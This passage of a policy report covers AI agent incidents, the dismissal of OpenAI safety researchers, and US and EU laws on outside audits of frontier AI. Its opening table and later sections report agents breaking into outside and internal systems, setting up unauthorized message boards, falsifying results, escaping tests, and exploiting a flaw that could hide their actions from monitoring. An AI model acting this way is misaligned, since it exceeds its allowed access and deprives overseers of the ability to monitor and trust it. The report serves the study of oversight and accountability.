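| Meta: an agent's bad advice led an employee to expose data to unauthorized staff | March | The exposure lasted about two hours | The Information, in March |
| Anthropic: models broke into three organizations during faulty tests | From April | Unclear | Anthropic, on July 30 |
| OpenAI: agents attacked Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16; OpenAI disclosed its agents' role later in July |
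| OpenAI: agents broke into OpenAI's own systems | July 13–19 | Unclear | OpenAI, at a security conference in August |
| OpenAI: agents probed US government websites | Summer | Unclear | OpenAI, by September 25 |
| OpenAI: an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | September 20 | By September 25 | OpenAI, by September 25 |

Hugging Face told the public about the break-in four days before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. In a letter published by Representative Casar's office, members of Congress complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days and still hadn't released the logs. At Anthropic, at least three months passed between the first break-in and the announcement.

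These delays are poor evidence of secrecy. The time between an incident and its discovery mainly shows how well a company monitors its agents. Only the time between discovery and disclosure shows how willing it is to tell people, and for half of these incidents the date of discovery is unclear. A company may also have a good reason to wait while it warns the victim and fixes the flaw. Security researchers commonly give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

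The table can't be used to rank the companies either. Google doesn't appear in it, but neither would a company that had incidents and never disclosed them. The Decoder reports that METR counted 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from tests or falsified results. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro. That is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the state may be counting different things than METR did.

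According to METR's report, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. METR doesn't say when the researchers noticed. If they knew in May, people at OpenAI may have got used to a warning sign, as NASA's engineers did with the shuttle's O-rings. If they only found out after the attack, the problem was with monitoring.

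### What former employees could say in 2024

OpenAI's disputes with its own safety staff began well before the Hugging Face attack. In April 2024 it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said the company had given him an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*.

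Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. One of them, Jan Leike, had helped lead a team working on how to control highly capable AI. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up equity to remain free to criticize the company.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. The threat alone could still have kept people from criticizing the company. OpenAI soon released most former employees from the agreement.

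That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." VentureBeat printed the full text. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

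- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- to let employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against someone who makes confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its board's new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company-run hotline lets employees report concerns, but it is not the independent recipient that the letter's signatories had asked for. A group of senators also wrote to OpenAI that summer. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers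 and asked whether the company followed the same practices.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI employees who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Kokotajlo knew the company from the inside, but his account isn't neutral because he had left in protest.

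### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

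The dismissals followed a leak investigation. On September 1, The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's new model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused." According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security staff later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving the reporters any confidential information.

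All three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

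Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had first removed company secrets from it. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

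OpenAI says its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public. It denies that safety concerns or speaking out had anything to do with the dismissals, and says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

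OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It said Wang's access to the email account wasn't a problem in itself. The company generally keeps employment matters private and has given no public details of the misconduct. Even Mowshowitz, who calls the dismissals a tragedy, accepts that there could be legal, ethical and practical reasons for this silence.

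OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or who received it. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source. It also isn't clear whether OpenAI had told Korbak which channels to use with METR, whether it fired all three researchers for the same reason, or whether their views influenced the decision. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a real rule and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against a critic.

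Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on," according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, and don't show how many employees feel this way. But whichever account is true, staff have reason to be more careful, because they know a colleague lost his job after working closely with outside investigators and don't know exactly what he did wrong.

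In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The following month, OpenAI published protocols for its new evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, including a section on conversations with employees. Clearer rules should make accidental violations less likely, but they can still be restrictive. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, for example, limits Apollo to employees on an approved list.

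### What the law protects

American whistleblower law has improved since the 2024 letter, though mainly in California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

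The act covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their own superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or private evaluators such as METR. A safety researcher could therefore be protected if she reports a danger to the attorney general but not if she tells an evaluator about it.

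Other laws cover some of what the act leaves out. A broader California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a superior. Federal securities rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the European Union, workers who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill for AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it when California's act took effect.

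An employee who wants to criticize her company publicly or speak candidly to an evaluator still depends largely on the company's promises for protection. It is unclear how these laws would apply to the three OpenAI researchers, because outsiders don't know what the researchers disclosed or to whom.

### Staff who let outsiders in

The Hugging Face investigation is also evidence of openness at OpenAI. The company had agreed to two days but allowed additional visits. Nine of its researchers spoke with the investigators in some depth during a busy period. OpenAI removed a safeguard that was hindering their analysis and eventually let them use its models at ten times the original rate. Its own check also helped show that the data it had provided were badly incomplete. METR had a reason to be polite when it called the exercise an excellent precedent, but OpenAI did allow the additional visits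 and supply more data.

Before the dismissals, some OpenAI employees also felt free to criticize the company in public. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. OpenAI later fired both Korbak and Wang and won't explain why, which makes their posts weaker evidence of an open culture.

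Outside findings have changed some practices. During their pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. Reuters reports that they also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits. OpenAI says the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards, but it was already expanding the monitoring system, so the findings don't account for every improvement. The link is clearer for the 2024 agreements, because OpenAI dropped their ban on criticism for most former employees within days of the press reports.

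OpenAI also seems to be putting more effort into safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of documented workweeks spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The company hired people for this work and moved researchers to it from other projects, and growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident. The figure is self-reported and measures effort rather than results. The timing suggests that the incident contributed to the increase, but it doesn't show how much was due to the attack itself and how much to the outsiders who publicized its scale.

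## The dispute over compulsory audits of AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted evaluators voluntarily in 2026, and either company could stop doing so. Since 2024, American lawmakers have tried several times to require outside audits by law. The companies now support some of these efforts, but every audit rule adopted so far lets the company choose its own auditor.

### California's first attempt

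In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of helping to cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack with mass casualties. From January 1, 2026, it would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance.

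The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) let the attorney general read the auditor's full report on request but exempted the report from the state's public records law. It also required the safety plan to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the company had followed it.

Anthropic (2024) wrote to legislators in July that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed new agency and to bar the state from suing over an inadequate safety plan before harm occurred. It argued that safety methods were still experimental and that officials might require the wrong ones. Anthropic proposed instead that each company decide what went into its plan and publish it. The state could punish the company for lying about the plan, and the company would share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

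Anthropic attached a long list of changes, none of which concerned audits. Audits would have fitted its alternative well, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its plan no matter who wrote the plan.

Legislators accepted many of the amendments. On August 21 Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it wasn't certain. Nidumolu reported that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, and that Meta said the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and asked for a veto (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Supporters pointed to a poll in which 82% of California voters backed the core provisions, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #40* from the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had co-sponsored the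 bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, arguing that it would curtail innovation, according to Local News Matters' *Newsom's AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models* (2025). In his veto message, he also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The veto also blocked the audit clause, although neither Anthropic nor the governor had made the clause a main complaint.

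### How audits dropped out of two later laws

Newsom then appointed a panel of researchers, who suggested in March 2025 that an independent party should evaluate advanced models. In their final report in June, they also favored a safe harbor for outside evaluators, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at one stage required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill in September 2025. When Newsom signed it, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) listed incident reporting, whistleblower protection and civil penalties among its provisions, but no audit. The law requires large developers to describe in their published safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to use third parties in any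 particular way.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote a letter to Newsom titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked California to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed a voluntary agreement, either the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that states lack the national security expertise for the most sophisticated tests. He did not mention SB 53 or audits, so the letter doesn't show that OpenAI got the audits removed.

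In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in 2025 with a requirement for a yearly third-party audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The version that takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires no audit. Both states still require companies to publish safety plans, which the leading companies were already writing, but dropped the requirement for an outsider to check them.

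Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state AI laws like New York's. The group chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

### What the rules require

| | Who must have an outside check | What the outsider judges | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | How dangerous the model is | In use |
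| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Whether the company complies with the act | Enacted |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Depends on the assessment the company seeks | Enacted, taking effect in stages |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Whether internal controls work | Signed, but unenforceable |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Large developers, with a stricter check for the very largest | Compliance and, for the very largest, whether precautions are adequate | Bill in the House |

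The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and they can show compliance by signing the code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter, which Charnock and colleagues quote, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models.

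A company may skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full risk assessment. The second is when it looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

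The exception for companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the company decides who is qualified and what terms to offer. A developer that offered four days and a strict confidentiality agreement might honestly report that no qualified evaluator had accepted. Appendix 3.5 is also about testing models, so an evaluator could meet its requirements without seeing how the company monitors its own agents.

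Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of ..." with the section of the act that covers their safety frameworks. The auditor can therefore catch a company that promises to test every model and doesn't, but may have nothing to report if the company promises very little and keeps its word.

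California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Under SB 813, auditors can apply to become state-approved "independent verification organizations."

Starting in 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered people from selling certain AI audits. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, take a job if a financial or other interest would be expected to impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past year. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. The law defines an audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the definition might not cover a test of whether a model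 can help make a weapon.

Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to carry out both laws faster. Officials must publish the criteria for approved organizations by May 1, 2027, and finish the main work on the registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked whether the state should require auditors to work on site at AI developers.

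On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess the controls, what makes assessors independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different checks. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter definitions, but she is right that the accord needs them.

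### What California and Congress may do next

On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations from a new group of four experts. The experts propose that California set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

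The experts want the state to license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who lose their independence or technical competence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they also suggest considering whether state officials, rather than the companies, should assign auditors. The same reform made pollution reports more honest in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers.

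These are only recommendations, and the legislature did not reconvene until December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) divides developers by size:

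- A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would need a yearly audit of its compliance, and would have to publish a redacted report.
- A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also need a licensed verification organization to assess continuously whether its precautions are good enough, with access to unredacted records at any time.

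A verification organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. Violating the audit rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day. A bad audit result would therefore have consequences, as it does for an airliner or a drug.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan began reworking the bill that month and might proceed without him. Her new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. It would also let states keep stricter laws, whereas the July version would have overridden state rules on audits.

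Democrats won both chambers in November, which may help Trahan, but any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends in January must be reintroduced. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a privacy advocate and a Utah legislator both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive law within a year.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, considers outside audits insufficient on their own and wants a government agency to review frontier models itself, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter from Amuse on X.

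### Why OpenAI and Anthropic came round

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both supported some form of regulation with outside checks. Anthropic welcomed the California experts' attention to independent evaluation. According to Amuse on X, the *Washington Examiner* reported that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told an industry conference that large developers and safety advocates both supported third-party audits.

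Anthropic may have changed its mind less than it seems. In 2024 it had already written that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It opposed detailed rules then partly because its own safety policy was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous when first used. That was a reason to wait, and the company has since had two more years of practice. There is less public evidence that OpenAI has changed its mind, and it has consistently said it prefers federal rules.

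Fear after the 2026 incidents probably explains the timing of the latest promises. In September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, both companies pledged to embed evaluators. Newsom's September order and the California experts' recommendations also followed the incidents. But that fear can't explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year earlier. The incidents also gave companies more reason to worry about what lawmakers might do if they refused audits. A company can more easily accept an auditor it chooses than a government reviewer or an official with the power to shut a model down.

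OpenAI's record best fits a preference for one national rule. The company asked for federal regulation in 2024, asked California to accept federal and European agreements in 2025, and then supported a bill that would have overridden state audit laws.

Companies have a reasonable complaint about inconsistent rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the information they need to do it. His group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

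OpenAI's response to Trahan's rewrite will show how much the national rule matters to the company. If it keeps supporting the bill when states can still impose stricter audits, it probably wants the audits or at least accepts them. Withdrawing its support would show that it mainly wanted a single set of rules.

Companies that help write a law can also make it less demanding. In a 2024 letter, Anthropic asked California to let developers choose the contents of their safety plans, drop the new agency, and extend the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 72 hours to 15 days. SB 53 broadly followed all three suggestions. The letter may not have caused the changes, since other companies were lobbying and Newsom had vetoed the stricter bill. But the outcome shows that a company can sincerely support regulation and still get rules close to its existing practice. The 2026 experts want to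 cut the 15 days to 48 hours, and Anthropic's reaction to that proposal may reveal more than its general praise.

People also move between government panels and companies. Tino Cuéllar, who welcomed the November recommendations on Anthropic's behalf, co-led Newsom's 2025 panel before joining the company. Officials need people with his expertise, but his move shows how hard it is to separate the experts who design the rules from the companies that must follow them.

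These explanations can all be partly true. OpenAI seems to care most about the national rule, while Anthropic's support seems to come from both long-held concern and an interest in rules it can already meet. The companies' motives are a reason to look closely at who would choose the auditor and write the standards, but they don't settle whether audits are a good idea.

### Too few auditors and no agreed standards

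AI companies would find it hard to comply with an audit requirement if no auditors were available. Amuse on X imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. The shortage would stop construction as effectively as a ban. AI evaluators are already struggling to hire, and a company like OpenAI could book most of them, leaving its smaller rivals to wait.

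Supporters reply that compulsory audits create customers, which gives new auditors a reason to enter the business. Illinois has allowed time for this by starting its audits in 2028. The FRONTIER Act would let auditors subcontract specialized work and would have the Government Accountability Office report on the market every year. Accounting and security firms could supply people who know how to check records and controls, though they would need to work with specialists who understand the models. But a deadline may attract auditors who aren't ready. It seems better to begin with the few largest developers and add others as the market grows.

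The lack of auditing standards is a more serious objection. Schruers said lawmakers should first decide what an audit would measure and suggested drawing on bodies such as ISO. Anthropic called safety plans "wet clay" in 2024 and warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor practices.

An auditor can check a company against its own published plan, as will happen in Illinois. The auditor doesn't need a general theory of AI safety to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised. SB 1047 would have made this easier by requiring plans that a third party could check. But customers could mistake a clean report for a finding that the model is safe, even if the auditor never considered that question.

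The FRONTIER Act would require auditors of the very largest developers to judge whether precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No evaluator has a reliable way to measure either the benefits or the risk. The federal government would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety plans and rules for auditors, which is very little time to turn an open research problem into a standard. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted parts of its audit provisions clarified, according to Capitol Releases.

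Even with good standards, companies might do only what the law requires. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that this can make it harder for assessors to win staff support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, worries more about voluntary tests that companies run for show, and thinks strong legal requirements would prevent them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so their peers can judge the quality of the work.

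### Small firms and lawsuits

A yearly audit would take a larger share of a small company's budget than of OpenAI's. Lehane asked California to exempt startups from rules that larger companies are better able to bear, and most of the proposals use thresholds to exempt them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup that had trained a frontier model but spent only $300 million on AI in three years would have to publish a report on the model's risks, but would not need an audit. Such thresholds answer most of the objection about the burden on small companies, at least for audits.

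But exemptions leave gaps. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because a smaller model might also be dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act's revenue test, a laboratory that spent billions on research but had nothing to sell could escape both kinds of audit. Its models might be very capable, and it would have no customers to notice their faults. Lawmakers could close this gap by basing the test on spending alone.

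Under one of California's new laws, an audit can also help reduce a company's legal liability for harm caused by AI, according to Mondaq. If the company picks an undemanding auditor, a favorable report could help it in court against someone its model had injured.

Audits should arguably carry some legal weight, since fear of lawsuits can otherwise discourage companies from looking for problems. A fair compromise would be to let a company cite an audit as evidence of reasonable care but never as a complete defense. A court could then ask who chose the auditor, what the auditor saw and whether the company fixed the problems the auditor found.

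A separate problem is how far to protect auditors from liability. In a June 2026 draft of the federal legislation, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan proposed making licensed auditors immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited. A small nonprofit could hardly insure itself against a catastrophe, so without some protection the few qualified evaluators might refuse the work. But full immunity would remove one reason to be careful, leaving the threat of losing a license as the main one. Trahan's office did not list the immunity in its summary of the July bill, which would prohibit verification organizations from making material misrepresentations in their reports.
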